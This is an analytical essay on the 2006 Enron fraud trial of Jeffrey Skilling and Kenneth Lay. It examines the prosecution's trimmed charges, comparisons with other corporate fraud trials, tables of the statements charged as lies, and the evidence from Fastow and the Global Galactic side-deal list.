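Prosecutors rested on 28 March 2006 and asked Judge Lake to dismiss three more counts against Skilling and one against Lay. They had presented no evidence on those counts, according to Reuters' *U.S. trims charges against Enron's Lay, Skilling* (2006). A spokeswoman for the Task Force said the request was partly "for the purpose of economy". In Pasha's *Some charges dropped, Enron prosecution rests* (2006), the securities lawyer Thomas Ajamie suggested that prosecutors also wanted to avoid a conviction on a count that the evidence did not support, which would give the defendants a ground for appeal. Appeal courts had recently overturned the prominent convictions of Andersen and the banker Frank Quattrone.

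The March cuts did little to reduce the role of accounting. The three dropped counts against Skilling concerned a quarterly report, a letter to the auditors, and a conference call, and the one dropped against Lay also concerned a conference call. The table shows how Skilling's charges changed.

| Subject of the counts against Skilling | Start of trial | Sent to the jury |
|---|---|---|
| The Raptors | 1 | 1 |
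| Annual and quarterly reports | 7 | 6 |
| Letters to auditors | 6 | 5 |
| Statements to analysts | 6 | 5 |
| Insider trading | 10 | 10 |
| Conspiracy | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 28 |

The counts in the first three rows, which all depended directly on Enron's accounts, made up 14 of 31 counts (45%) before the cut and 12 of 28 (43%) after it. Petrocelli said prosecutors were moving away from accounting fraud, and their witnesses did reflect that shift, but their charges hardly did.

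### Lies and choices

Hueston opened for the prosecution on 31 January. "This is not a case about accounting," he told the jury. "It's about lies and choices." The slogan fitted the law quite well, because prosecutors had to prove both that statements were false ("lies") and that the deception was deliberate ("choices").

Hueston arranged his speech to match. The legal analyst Andrew Cohen, who was in the courtroom, noticed that Hueston did not mention SPEs until about a third of the way through, or Fastow for nearly an hour. By then, Cohen wrote in *Prosecutors Keep It Simple*, jurors had heard one example after another of what the defendants knew privately and what they said publicly.

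But Hueston still talked about accounting. Pasha reports in *Enron prosecutor tells of 'lies and choices'* that Hueston said Enron had taken $14 million from its reserves to raise its profit by two cents a share, after Causey had warned Skilling and Lay that the SEC's standards did not allow it. Hueston also promised that Fastow would testify about sham sales. Wade Goodwyn, a radio reporter who heard the speech, said in NPR's *Prosecutors Lay Out Case in Enron Fraud Trial* that he expected the trial to be about both accounting and lying, and the charges that went to the jury involved both.

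Kathryn Ruemmler returned to the theme of choices when she began the closing argument in May. She also told jurors that the case was "not about what caused the bankruptcy" and that they need not worry about it, according to Electricity Forum's *Prosecutor sums up 'flat lies' in Enron collapse*. This was an important simplification, because economists could argue for years about whether the press, short sellers and panic had destroyed Enron, as the defence said. Jurors could accept that explanation and still convict, since none of the charges required proof that the defendants' lies had brought the company down.

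Prosecutors did not entirely follow Ruemmler's advice. She called the defence's explanation absurd, and two days later Sean Berkowitz argued that Enron had fallen because the truth was coming out after years of lies. He finished with a large black and white poster of the words "Truth" and "Lies". Yet the Los Angeles Times' *Jurors Begin Deliberating Enron Case* reported that in the same speech he said the prosecution had proved a conspiracy "to cook the books". Berkowitz's poster gave jurors a simple choice, but many of the lies they had to consider were statements about profits in Enron's accounts.

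### The earlier trials

By January 2006, prosecutors had seen the results of three other Enron trials and several trials of executives elsewhere. The table lists the five most relevant to the decision to simplify.

| Trial | Charges | Verdict | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arthur Andersen, 2002 | One count of obstructing justice | Guilty | The Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 2005 |
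| Nigerian barges, 2004 | Conspiracy and fraud over one deal, against six defendants | Five guilty, one acquitted | An appeals court reversed most of the convictions in August 2006 |
| Enron Broadband, 2005 | Nearly 200 charges against five defendants | Some acquittals, no verdict on the rest | Prosecutors brought narrower charges and held retrials |
| Bernard Ebbers of WorldCom, 2005 | Nine counts of fraud, conspiracy and false filings | Guilty on all | An appeals court upheld the conviction in July 2006 |
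| Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, 2005 | 36 counts, including fraud and money laundering | Not guilty on all | Prosecutors charged him with unrelated bribery |

Andersen's trial was about destroying documents, not about whether its audits were right. Its Houston office had shredded 2,380 pounds of paper in a single day as the SEC began asking about Enron. Commentators expected a quick conviction, but Landsman, relying on interviews in the Houston Chronicle, writes that the jury's first vote was six to six. After seven days the jurors told the judge that they could not agree. She urged them to keep trying, and they convicted on the tenth day.

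The jurors finally agreed because of a memo in which Duncan wrote that he had told Enron it would be misleading to call its large losses "non-recurring". Nancy Temple, an Andersen lawyer, advised him to cut the word "misleading". Jurors reportedly discounted Duncan's testimony about the shredding, although he was the government's main witness, and based their decision on Temple's edit. Prosecutors had not made the edit central to their case.

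Anyone could compare the two versions of the memo and see that the word had been removed. But this small, checkable fact could not settle the dispute by itself, because the charge depended on why Temple wanted the word removed, and the comparison could not show that. The Supreme Court later reversed the conviction because the judge had not correctly explained the state of mind that the crime required, so the jury had reached its verdict with a faulty account of what it had to infer from the edit.

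The barges trial is closer to the case against Skilling and Lay, because it did involve accounting. Prosecutors, including Ruemmler, alleged that Enron had sold Merrill Lynch an interest in some power barges with a promise to take it back, so the sale was a loan and the profit was false. Jurors had to understand only one deal and decide whether someone had made that promise. They convicted four Merrill Lynch executives and one from Enron, and acquitted an Enron accountant.

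The barges convictions failed on appeal because the court held that honest-services fraud did not cover employees who had pursued a goal their employer had set for them, not because the case was too complicated. That ruling came after the verdict on Skilling and Lay, so in January 2006 prosecutors could still regard the barges trial as a success.

The Enron Broadband trial was the prosecutors' clearest failure. They accused executives of exaggerating the capabilities and value of the division's network, which required long technical testimony. The jury acquitted three of the five defendants on some charges and reached no verdict on the rest. Brickey counts 24 acquittals and 168 undecided charges, while the New York Times reported 164 counts in total. Several lawyers said afterwards that prosecutors had learned to simplify.

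Some of the failure may instead have come from the judge's decision to declare a mistrial after only four days of deliberation. Prosecutors objected strongly, and some observers thought it was too soon for so large a case. A longer deliberation might have produced convictions, or more acquittals. In the first retrial, in May 2006, a new jury convicted one defendant and acquitted another.

Prosecutors used the same division at the start of the case against Skilling. This time Hueston began with recordings of Skilling describing the business one way to employees and another way to analysts, rather than with what the network could do.

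### Ebbers and Scrushy

Ebbers and Scrushy had both run companies with enormous accounting frauds, and both said they had not known about them. Former finance chiefs testified against each man. A New York jury convicted Ebbers in March 2005, but an Alabama jury acquitted Scrushy that June.

WorldCom's fraud was easier to explain than Enron's. The company had recorded ordinary running costs as investments, which made its expenses look smaller and its profits larger. Ebbers testified, which Brickey thinks hurt him more than it helped. When he appealed, the court held that prosecutors did not have to prove that WorldCom had broken particular accounting rules if they proved that he had intentionally misled investors. The decision followed the approach of *Simon* and would have helped the Enron prosecutors if it had come a few months earlier.

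The case against Scrushy looked stronger before trial. All five of HealthSouth's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty and were cooperating. Prosecutors initially charged him with more than 80 counts and later cut them to 36. The trial lasted five months, and Brickey describes some of the testimony as mind-numbing.

Jurors had other reasons to acquit, though. They distrusted witnesses who had made deals with prosecutors, including one who had cheated on his taxes and another who had been unfaithful to his wife. No documents tied Scrushy directly to the fraud. He was also on trial in his home town and ran an effective publicity campaign there. The Enron prosecutors had more to fear from these problems than from the number of counts. They too relied on cooperating witnesses and lacked incriminating documents, and dropping auditors from the witness list would not make Fastow more trustworthy.

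### How much the trials say about simplicity

In theory, a simple case should help prosecutors. William Tyson, a professor of legal studies, told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, that complexity favours the defence because the government has to prove its case. A juror who cannot follow the evidence should have a reasonable doubt and acquit. This advantage is smaller if the defence asks jurors to believe a complicated story of its own. Branson (2006), in *Ebbers to Scrushy to Skilling and Lay*, observed that defence lawyers in these trials were offering rival versions of events instead of trying to raise reasonable doubts.

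The five trials give Tyson some support, but not strong support. Prosecutors won convictions in the three with relatively simple cases (Andersen, the barges and Ebbers) and none at first in the two with sprawling ones. If simplicity made no difference, three convictions would still fall on the three simple cases one time in ten, because there are ten ways to choose three trials from five. The convictions may also have made those cases look simpler in hindsight.

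The pattern is less clear in a larger sample. Brickey followed 46 defendants in 23 corporate fraud prosecutions up to the end of January 2006. Juries had convicted 18, acquitted 11 and failed to agree on 15, and the other two were Skilling and Lay. The banker Quattrone is an obvious exception. He faced only three counts of obstructing justice, over an order to destroy files, yet his first jury could not agree, and it took a second jury to convict him.

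The two trials of Dennis Kozlowski and Mark Swartz, the former heads of the conglomerate Tyco, are the best comparison because the defendants and the alleged thefts were the same in both. The first trial lasted six months, with 48 witnesses and about 700 exhibits, and ended without a verdict. For the second, prosecutors halved the number of witnesses and dropped much of the evidence about the men's extravagant spending, and the jury convicted both men.

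Simplifying the case probably helped prosecutors in the Tyco retrial, but they also knew the defence's arguments by then. The judge had ended the first trial because of publicity about a juror who seemed likely to hold out against conviction, so the longer case may already have persuaded most of the other jurors.

Jurors' complaints are more direct evidence that overloading a case can backfire. A trial of four executives from the telephone company Qwest ended in two acquittals and no verdict on the other two men. Jurors said afterward that the government "threw everything" at the defendants and hoped something would stick. Prosecutors then charged Qwest's former chief executive only with insider trading and did not try to link him to the accounting fraud.

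Brickey did not measure how complex each case was, so her figures cannot show how much simplicity helps prosecutors. They also leave out most of the people prosecutors convicted. In an earlier count, covering March 2002 to July 2004, she found 73 guilty pleas and only eight jury convictions. Defendants facing a simple, strong case have the most reason to plead guilty, so many of the cases that would best test whether simplicity helps may never have reached a jury.

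## The statements charged as lies and how each could be checked

The jury convicted Skilling and Lay on every count about what they had told investors, employees or auditors. Jurors could check only a few of the disputed statements against records alone. For most of the others, they first had to decide how Enron should have booked a loss or what a vague word meant. The table lists twelve statements, roughly from the easiest to check to the hardest. The contrary facts it gives are those that prosecutors or the SEC alleged.

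| Date, speaker and audience | Statement | Contrary fact | What a juror had to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2001, Skilling to the SEC | He sold Enron shares only because of September 11 | He tried to sell 200,000 shares on 6 September | The earlier order shows that he had another reason |
| 23 March 2001, Skilling to analysts | EBS was "moving people around", not laying them off | EBS was laying people off | The job cuts were more than a reshuffle |
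| 22 January 2001, Mark Koenig to analysts, with Skilling present | A one-off deal was "a fairly small amount" of EBS's revenue | It brought in $53 million of $63 million | Skilling was responsible for letting the answer stand |
| 26 September 2001, Lay to employees | He had bought Enron stock in the last couple of months | He bought $4 million and sold $24 million | Leaving out the sales was misleading |
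| 12 July 2001, Skilling to analysts | EES "had an outstanding second quarter" | EES lost hundreds of millions of dollars | Losses that Enron had moved to Wholesale still belonged to EES |
| 23 March 2001, Skilling to analysts | EBS was having "a great quarter" | EBS had almost no revenue from its main businesses | One-off deals did not make the quarter a good one |
| 22 January 2001, Skilling to analysts | California had "little impact" on results | Enron had large hidden profits and unpaid bills there | Enron should have reported them |
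| 25 January 2001, Skilling to analysts | Enron was a "logistics company" | Wholesale made most of its profit from trading | The label was a claim about where profits came from |
| 25 January 2001, Skilling to analysts | EES and EBS had "sustainable high earnings power" | EBS had never made a profit from its main businesses | The phrase was more than sales talk |
| 16 October 2001, Lay to analysts | Large losses were "nonrecurring" | Enron had treated gains on the same assets as ordinary profit | The losses needed the same label as the gains |
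| 12 October 2001, Lay to a credit rating agency | Enron would make no more write-downs | Wessex Water had lost up to $700 million of its value | Accounting rules required Enron to disclose the loss |
| March 2000 to May 2001, Skilling to auditors | Enron's accounts followed accounting principles | The accounts included sham sales and hedges | The accounting was wrong |

A conviction does not show that the jury thought every remark in the table was false. In the Los Angeles Times list of charges, a single count covers the whole conference of 25 January 2001, and one false and important remark was enough to convict. Prosecutors used Skilling's testimony to the SEC to support a count of insider trading, not as a separate charge.

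### Skilling's sale in September 2001

Skilling sold 500,000 Enron shares on 17 September 2001, the day the stock market reopened after the September 11 attacks. His broker's confirmation lists proceeds of $15,587,305 before fees (Schwab, 2001). In December 2001, he told the SEC that the attacks had scared him and that "there was no other reason" for the sale.

Prosecutors had a recording of Skilling's call to the broker Glenn Ray on the afternoon of 6 September. In the Department of Justice transcript, Skilling first asks to bet against another 400,000 shares of the power company AES by borrowing the shares and selling them. Then he says, "I'd also like to sell 200,000 shares of Enron." Ray sees that Schwab still lists Skilling as an Enron affiliate, and Skilling tells him to hold the order until Enron sends a letter.

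Prado explained that Schwab would have had to tell the SEC and the public about a sale by an affiliate. Skilling supplied the letter on 10 September, but the 11 September attacks closed the markets before he could sell. When he placed the order again on 17 September, he allegedly told Ray that he did not want people at Enron to know.

Jurors could compare the call with what Skilling had told the SEC without an expert's help. Deseret News' *Did 9/11 prompt Skilling to sell* reports that his lawyer, Ron Woods, got Ray to agree that the market was dropping on 17 September. The falling market might explain why Skilling sold two and a half times as many shares as he had first ordered, but it cannot explain the first order. His evidence to the SEC was therefore wrong unless he had forgotten the call.

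But a false explanation did not by itself make the sale insider trading. According to the Department of Justice's indictment, the inside information was that Enron's published results and its executives' public statements were false. So even the count with the clearest lie depended partly on whether the accounts were false. It was the only one of Skilling's ten insider trading counts on which the jury convicted him.

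### Lay's purchases and sales

On 26 September 2001, Lay answered employees' questions in an online forum. One employee asked why Enron did not push its managers to buy company stock. Lay replied that he had strongly encouraged senior officers to buy, and that "some, including myself, have done so over the last couple of months" (Enron, 2001). He called the stock "an incredible bargain".

Lay's statement about buying was true. He had bought about $4 million of Enron stock in those two months, but the Department of Justice alleged that he had also sold $24 million of it in private transactions. Employees had no easy way to find out, because Lay was selling to Enron itself and the rules at the time let an executive wait a year before reporting such sales to the SEC.

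Lay's defence was that he had chosen to buy shares but had been forced to sell them. He had borrowed heavily against his Enron shares, and when the price fell, his lenders made margin calls, demanding that he repay part of the loans or pledge more security. If he sold only to meet those calls, the sales revealed little about his opinion of the company, and leaving them out was less misleading.

Hueston challenged this with an example, recorded in Famous Trials' *Cross-examination by Hueston*. On 25 July 2001 Lay faced a margin call of $483,426. He sold $4 million of stock to Enron, more than eight times what he needed. Lay answered that when he used his credit line with Enron, he usually took the full amount. This hurt his defence badly, because no lender had forced him to raise the other $3.5 million. Still, it was only one sale, and other margin calls may have been much larger.

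In the same answer, Lay gave employees a small hint of money trouble when he told them that the fall in the share price had badly hurt many senior managers and limited how much stock they could buy. But an employee reading this would have thought that managers were struggling to buy more stock, not that Lay was selling his.

The jury could easily check the amounts. It also had to judge whether a true statement was misleading because it left out the other half, which did not require knowledge of accounting.

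### Results that depended on where Enron put its losses

By early 2001 EES faced hundreds of millions of dollars in losses. Besides the unpaid Californian bills, it had overvalued some contracts and could not pass a new electricity surcharge on to customers. Enron moved EES's risk-management books, and the losses with them, into Wholesale. Skilling told analysts in April that the aim was to get the best people working on risk. In July he said EES had an outstanding quarter and was "firmly on track" to earn $225 million that year.

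The SEC alleged that EES reported a profit of $40 million for the first quarter of 2001 when it should have reported a loss of $694 million. On those figures, the amount that Enron hid, in millions of dollars, was:

40 − (−694) = 734

To reach its target for the year, EES would then have had to earn this much in the remaining three quarters:

225 − (−694) = 919

If the SEC was right, EES was far from on track. But the calculation is correct only if the losses belonged to EES. Moving a loss from one division to another does not change a company's total profit, and companies sometimes have good reasons to reorganise. Skilling testified that people had told him the change followed accounting principles. His lawyers argued that the losses had not occurred, or were only possible losses that Enron had already set aside enough money to cover.

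The appeals court accepted none of this. In a second opinion in 2011, Prado wrote that the losses were real and that EES should have booked them under the mark-to-market rules it claimed to follow. He added that Wholesale had no experience with retail contracts, so the change did not make Enron more efficient. These are good reasons to call Skilling's statement false, but the first is a conclusion about accounting.

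Skilling is often quoted as saying on 23 March 2001 that EBS was "having a great quarter". Prado's first opinion gives a fuller version, "a great quarter on the intermediation side of the bandwidth business". Intermediation here means buying and selling network capacity. Skilling complained that prosecutors had edited his statements selectively. The court disagreed, but the short version of this quotation does leave out an important limit, that he was praising only the intermediation side.

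The full sentence was still hard to defend. EBS's managers had told Skilling that the division was making almost no revenue from its main businesses and would probably lose $146 million that quarter, against a target of $30 million. Enron then cut costs and sold the future income from some EBS contracts for money up front. A juror who saw such sales as a normal part of the business might have thought the division had recovered well.

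Skilling's denial of layoffs in the same call was easier to check. He said EBS was moving people around within the division and called this very good news. But prosecutors alleged that he had told employees in Portland, Oregon, that jobs would be lost because of a "total meltdown" in the broadband industry.

The clearest false figure came from Mark Koenig, Enron's head of investor relations. On 22 January 2001 an analyst asked where EBS's revenue had come from, and Skilling told Koenig to answer. EBS had recently sold the future income from a video-on-demand venture with Blockbuster. Koenig said that this sale accounted for "a fairly small amount" of EBS's revenue. He later admitted, in a statement that the Department of Justice used as an exhibit, that it had brought in $53 million of the quarter's $63 million. That is 84%, so his answer was false regardless of one's view of the sale itself.

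Skilling had listened without correcting him. The jury could hold that silence against Skilling only if it believed he knew the real figure. The Honolulu Advertiser reported that when Skilling's lawyer pressed Koenig on the point, Koenig could not say for certain that Skilling had knowingly done anything improper.

Skilling's remark about California in the same call was much harder to judge. "For Enron, the situation in California had little impact on fourth quarter results," he said, and repeated it. The crisis had affected Enron in two opposite ways. High energy prices had brought Wholesale huge trading profits, and Enron had put hundreds of millions of dollars of those profits into reserves. But EES could not collect what the utilities owed it, and Enron covered the shortfall with reserves inside Wholesale.

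Skilling's remark may have described Enron's published results fairly well, because Enron had hidden so much of the gain and the loss. To call the remark false, a juror had to decide either that Enron should have published different results or that investors would think he meant what had really happened in California. Jurors could not judge the remark just by comparing it with the published accounts, because the accounts might have been false in the same way.

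### The extra cents per share

Koenig, the first prosecution witness, told the jury about two quarters in which Enron had raised its profit at the last minute. Both changes involved the consensus estimate, the average of analysts' forecasts for a company's earnings per share.

In January 2000 Enron was about to announce fourth-quarter 1999 earnings of 30 cents a share, which matched the estimate. The day before the announcement, the estimate rose to 31 cents. Koenig told Skilling and Causey. Causey said he would "work on it", according to a news report on CorpWatch, and Enron announced 31 cents. Koenig recalled Lay saying the next day that the profit had been 30 cents when he went to bed and 31 when he woke up.

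The second change came in July 2000. The estimate for the second quarter and the figure in Enron's draft announcement were both 32 cents, but Skilling wanted 34. According to the government, he had Wholesale add $7 million to its earnings and then another $7 million, taking the money from a reserve. Prosecutors dated the bookkeeping entries to between 17 and 19 July, more than two weeks after the quarter ended. According to CBS News, Koenig testified that Enron's executives thought beating the estimate would maintain or increase the share price.

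If $14 million was worth two cents a share, the extra cent in January would have required about $7 million. It may have required much less, because companies round their earnings to the nearest cent. An increase from 30.4 cents to 30.5 would raise the announced figure from 30 to 31, and for Enron that tenth of a cent would have been only about $700,000. Koenig did not explain how Enron had found the extra cent.

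The defence gave two answers that are hard to reconcile. Skilling and Lay maintained that nobody had ever changed the figures, according to JURIST's *Ex-Enron exec says Lay, Skilling knew earnings claims exaggerated* (2006). But Petrocelli, cross-examining Koenig about January 2000, suggested that a company could legitimately look for more earnings after learning of a new estimate. Koenig disagreed, saying in testimony reported by NZ Herald that to "go back and sharpen the pencil and find another penny" was not a fair way to present the quarter.

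Petrocelli's suggestion is more reasonable than it sounds, because a company's profit depends partly on estimates. A reserve is an amount that a company holds back from its profit to cover a possible loss. Suppose Wholesale expected customers to leave between $80 million and $100 million of bills unpaid, and set aside $100 million. It could later decide that $86 million was enough and add the other $14 million to its profit. Both reserves fall within the range of honest estimates, so a juror who looked only at the final figure could not tell whether the risk had fallen or Skilling had wanted two more cents of earnings per share.

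The defence argued more generally that Enron's final reserves matched its real risks, and that any differences were too small to matter in accounting terms. One of its accounting experts testified that a company could choose a reserve to reach an earnings target if the result was a reasonable estimate. But he admitted that a company could do this only before the accounting period ended, so his testimony did not help the defence justify the entries made in July.

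Prosecutors asked why Enron had changed the reserve and mostly avoided arguing about its right size. The drafts showed earnings per share rising from 32 to 34 cents, and Koenig gave the reason. This made the episode much easier to follow, but it did not completely replace the accounting question, since a company can have a bad motive for choosing a correct number.

When the appeals court upheld the convictions in 2011, it relied on a third episode, from the fourth quarter of 2000. It thought the evidence of fraud in the other two quarters was strong but did not rely on it. Wholesale had by then set aside $873 million of trading income, far more than its risks required, according to the testimony. After the year ended, it released enough for Enron to report earnings of 41 cents a share, above a target of 34. A Wholesale accountant testified that he had released the money on Skilling's orders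 without considering how large the reserve should have been.

This evidence is better because the accountant described the decision himself. It also weakens the defence's reply that the final figure was reasonable, since nobody had tried to work out a reasonable figure. Enron then gave its auditors a document with false reasons for the transfer, which jurors could recognise as dishonest even without understanding the reserve.

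### Puffery and materiality

Skilling's lawyers argued that many of his remarks were puffery, meaning praise so vague or so clearly opinion that no reasonable investor would rely on it. Puffery is not material, so it cannot be securities fraud even if false.

They asked Judge Lake to tell jurors that four kinds of statement could not be material:

- general predictions and positive statements about a company's prospects
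- forward-looking statements that came with enough warnings or other true information
- false statements about facts that the market already knew
- vague self-praise and expressions of optimism

Lake refused. He gave the jurors only the general test of whether a statement was important to an investor, and told them that the law did not cover minor or meaningless misstatements.

The appeals court agreed with Lake. In his first opinion, Prado relied on *Virginia Bankshares v. Sandberg*, a 1991 Supreme Court decision about directors who had told shareholders that a merger paying $42 a share would give them a "high" value for their stock. The Supreme Court said that people reasonably expect directors to have some factual basis for such a word. A director who knows that the facts don't support it can therefore be lying, even though "high" has no exact meaning.

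Under this approach, jurors have to ask what facts an investor would expect to support the praise and whether the speaker knew those facts were missing. When Skilling said that EES and EBS had "sustainable high earnings power", investors would at least have expected the divisions to be able to make money. EBS had few customers and costs it could not support, and EES faced a potentially enormous loss.

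Skilling's side thought this made almost any optimism risky. *Skilling fires back*, a blog post about his reply to the ruling, summarises his argument that reasonable investors rely on facts and that the same court had dismissed cases over very similar remarks. This is a fair objection to calling a phrase like "strong franchises" a lie, since many chief executives say such things about struggling businesses.

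At the same conference, Skilling said that Enron's shares, then trading at just over $80, should be worth $126. He attributed $63 of that, or half, to EES and EBS, so he could hardly argue that the divisions' ability to earn money was unimportant to investors.

The "logistics company" label was a more specific claim. Skilling wanted investors to think that Wholesale made steady profits by delivering energy, when most of its profits came from trading. It once gained $485 million in one day and lost $551 million in another. Jurors didn't need to learn any accounting rules to see from figures like these that the business was risky.

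Skilling answered that Wholesale had one of the largest pipeline and distribution systems in the world, which let it supply customers and cover its trades. That supports calling Enron a logistics company as well as a trading company, but he had told analysts that it was "not a trading business". He had also warned a colleague that the stock would "get whacked" if investors thought it was one, which is good evidence that the label was material.

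A small change to the accounts could also be material. An accountant might have ignored the $14 million from reserves, which was only about 1.4% of the $979 million profit that Enron first reported for 2000. But it might have mattered to investors, because it turned a quarter that met the estimate into one that beat it.

### Forecasts and "nonrecurring" losses

Several of Lay's statements in his last months as chief executive were forecasts. In the September forum, an employee asked whether multibillion-dollar charges over Enron's troubled power plant at Dabhol, in India, would force the company into bankruptcy. "Absolutely not," Lay replied. Enron filed for bankruptcy 67 days later. Under Judge Lake's rule on predictions, that alone does not make Lay's answer a lie, and he was talking about the cost of only one plant.

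Lay also told employees that the third quarter was "looking great" and that Enron would "hit our numbers". Less than three weeks later, Enron announced a loss of about $1 billion. Prosecutors alleged that Lay knew the loss was coming. He could defend the forecast only by leaving that loss out of the numbers, roughly as Enron did when it called the losses "nonrecurring".

Investors often ignore a nonrecurring loss when they judge a company's performance, because they expect it to happen only once. Much of the $1 billion loss that Enron called nonrecurring came from closing the Raptors, which it would not do twice, so the label had some basis. But Enron had earlier counted gains on the assets in the Raptors as ordinary profit, which investors could expect to continue. Jurors could see the inconsistency by comparing the announcements, but they needed to know something about how companies should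 classify profits and losses to decide whether it was wrong.

On the same call, Lay attributed a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity to the early closing of the Raptors. The SEC alleged that most of the cut came from an accounting error that Enron would have had to correct even if it had kept the Raptors open. Lay's explanation for the cut was easier to attack because Enron admitted the error the following month, so a juror could see that he had given the wrong reason without working out the right accounting treatment.

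On 23 October, Lay told employees that Enron's liquidity, or access to cash, was "better than fine". The SEC alleged that Enron's only remaining source of cash was a $3 billion credit line, and that it had already had to offer its pipelines as security for another loan. Enron drew the whole $3 billion within three days. It is hard to call the company's position strong when the credit line was its last resort, though Lay could have argued that a company that can still borrow $3 billion has plenty of cash available.

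### The auditor letters and Wessex Water

Skilling signed five letters for Andersen saying that Enron's accounts followed accounting principles. These were among the hardest statements to judge, because nobody could call them false without finding something wrong in the accounts.

But jurors could test other assurances in the letters more easily. Skilling also told Andersen that Enron had properly recorded or disclosed its guarantees, whether written or oral. If jurors believed that he had promised Fastow that LJM would not lose money on Cuiaba, they could find this assurance false without deciding how Enron should have recorded the sale. They would still have had to reject the argument that such an oral promise did not bind Enron. Prosecutors could therefore rest much of their case about the letters on a conversation between Skilling and Fastow.

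The allegations about Wessex Water, an English utility, needed much more explanation. Enron had bought it for $2.4 billion. About $700 million of its recorded value was goodwill, the amount a buyer pays above the value of a company's separate assets minus its liabilities. In April 2000 a cut in the rates Wessex could charge reduced its expected revenue. A new accounting rule then required companies to assess their goodwill periodically and record any loss, instead of writing the goodwill down gradually.

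Enron's accountants concluded by early October 2001 that the company would have to disclose a loss on Wessex unless it planned to expand in the water business. They estimated that expanding would cost between $1.5 billion and $28 billion. The SEC alleged that on about 12 October Enron falsely told its auditors it was committed to expanding. At about the same time, Lay told a credit rating agency that Enron and its auditors had "scrubbed" the books and that no more write-downs were coming. Four days later he told analysts that Enron might have to write down up to $200 million of goodwill, a figure that left out Wessex.

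A juror could call Lay's assurance false because of Wessex only by accepting two accounting claims, that Wessex's goodwill had lost value and that Enron had to disclose the loss that autumn. The juror also had to accept that Enron did not really intend to expand its water business. That was much easier to judge, because a company running short of cash was unlikely to spend at least $1.5 billion on water. The claim about scrubbed books was also fairly easy to test, since the auditors could say whether they had finished their work, and the SEC alleged that they had not.

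The jury convicted Lay over the call to the rating agency, but its verdict does not show that it accepted the allegations about Wessex. The SEC said that Lay also knew Enron had overvalued its foreign assets by billions of dollars, and a juror could have relied on that instead.

Prosecutors dropped one of the most complicated allegations before the jury could consider it. The gaps in the Los Angeles Times list suggest that all three counts they dropped against Skilling in March concerned the first quarter of 2000. On a call about that quarter, Skilling attributed $220 million of earnings to Enron's energy investments. Prosecutors alleged that about $85 million of this came from a rise in Enron's own share price.

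Enron had a stake in JEDI, a partnership that owned Enron stock. A hedge fixed the value of that stock, so JEDI did not gain when the price rose. Enron lifted the hedge shortly before a January 2000 presentation about EBS that it expected to push up the price. After the price rose, Enron restored the hedge at the higher level and booked its share of the gain as ordinary profit. A juror would have had to follow all of this to see what was wrong with Skilling's description of the earnings.

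## How the prosecution proved that the defendants knew

Prosecutors had no document proving that Skilling or Lay knew their statements were false. They relied on former executives who testified about what they had told the two men or heard from them. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *In Enron trial, a novel*, most of the evidence linking the defendants to crimes came from conversations, conference calls and speeches.

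### A case without a smoking gun

Hueston wrote after the trial that prosecutors had feared acquittals. Lay did not use email and Skilling rarely did, so investigators found few careless remarks. Both men had taken advice from lawyers and auditors, and some of their conduct looked innocent. Skilling offered to return to Enron after he resigned, and shortly before the bankruptcy he tried to arrange a private buyout using some of his own money. When Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice president, warned Lay about accounting scandals in August 2001, Lay sent her memo to the company's general counsel and asked for an inquiry. He also kept many of his shares until they were worthless.

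The defence asked why a fraudster would want to go back to a company that he knew was collapsing. But Skilling could have lied about Enron's condition and still expected the company to recover. Ken Rice, who ran EBS, said Skilling had told him that Enron needed to "hang in there for a year or two" until EES and EBS improved. If Rice was right, Skilling was hiding losses that he thought were temporary, and his wish to return is weak evidence that he was honest.

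By December 2003 prosecutors believed they had enough evidence to charge Skilling, although they expected a difficult trial. The case against Lay had almost failed because they had investigated him for insider trading and could not show that he had sold shares for any reason except to meet margin calls. Several of the two men's subordinates were already cooperating, but most had run only one part of Enron and had seen little of the defendants.

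Hueston admitted that many of these witnesses had first told prosecutors only part of the truth. They told more as they accepted responsibility and reread old documents. He called this typical of white-collar cases, and it probably is. But a witness whose story grows over many interviews may also be learning what prosecutors want to hear.

### The pressure on Fastow

A grand jury indicted Andrew Fastow on 78 counts in October 2002, and his lawyers prepared to fight. Prosecutors then charged his wife, Lea, with tax crimes. Fastow had disguised kickbacks from one of his schemes as gift cheques to her and their sons, and she had signed a tax return that did not report the money as income. The government would normally have settled a tax case of that size without criminal charges, according to Famous Trials. Prosecutors hoped that the risk of his two young sons having both parents in prison for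 years would persuade Fastow to plead guilty.

The tactic worked, and in January 2004 Fastow pleaded guilty to two counts, agreed to serve ten years and gave up $23.8 million. His wife, Lea, still went to jail. Famous Trials describes the tactic as arguably unethical. The defence also had good reason to question Fastow's evidence, because a man trying to protect his family might exaggerate what his superiors knew.

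Fastow told prosecutors that Skilling had known about the fraud in the Raptors and that Lay had known Enron's true condition in its last months. Hueston thought Fastow's account alone barely improved either case, because jurors would not convict on the word of a man who had committed worse crimes than the defendants. JURIST's *Enron defense lawyers finish cross-examination of Fastow* (2006) reports that Fastow admitted he had stolen millions and had lied to investigators until he made his deal.

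Hueston also called Fastow "scrupulously consistent" in his interviews, which is too generous. According to Prado's opinion for the appeals court, the FBI wrote two long summaries of Fastow's interviews. In the first, from December 2003, Fastow listed the people who knew about the secret bargain behind the Raptors but did not name Skilling. Under that bargain, LJM2 would get its money back with a profit and would let Enron insure its investments at any value it liked. In the second, from January 2005, Fastow said Skilling had understood the bargain. The government explained that he had remembered more as he read more documents. That may be true, but his account changed on the point that mattered most to the case against Skilling.

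### Global Galactic

Fastow's handwritten list of side deals, Global Galactic, was the closest thing prosecutors had to conclusive proof. The three-page list set out what Enron still owed the LJM partnerships. Accounting Today's *Enron Memo Details Deals between Causey, Fastow* (2004) reported that it covered seven deals, and Causey and Fastow appeared to have initialled every page. Causey's calendar for 6 September 2000 included a half-hour meeting with Fastow marked "Global Galactic deal". Before he pleaded guilty, Causey had planned to deny ever reviewing or initialling the list.

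The initials and the calendar are good evidence that Fastow and Causey had an agreement, but prosecutors needed witnesses to show that Skilling knew about it. Skilling testified that he had never heard of the list or the deals on it. Fastow said that Skilling had acknowledged the agreement orally. Fastow had also written a page of talking points for a meeting with Skilling, which included confirming Global Galactic, and he recalled going through them "pretty completely".

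Petrocelli attacked the list's history. Fastow said he had destroyed the original in 2001, misplaced a copy and found it in May 2004. Petrocelli argued that the copy had appeared in April, when Fastow badly needed something to offer prosecutors and a judge was about to sentence his wife, Lea. The calendar entry makes forgery unlikely, but the timing gave Fastow a reason to exaggerate what the list proved about Skilling.

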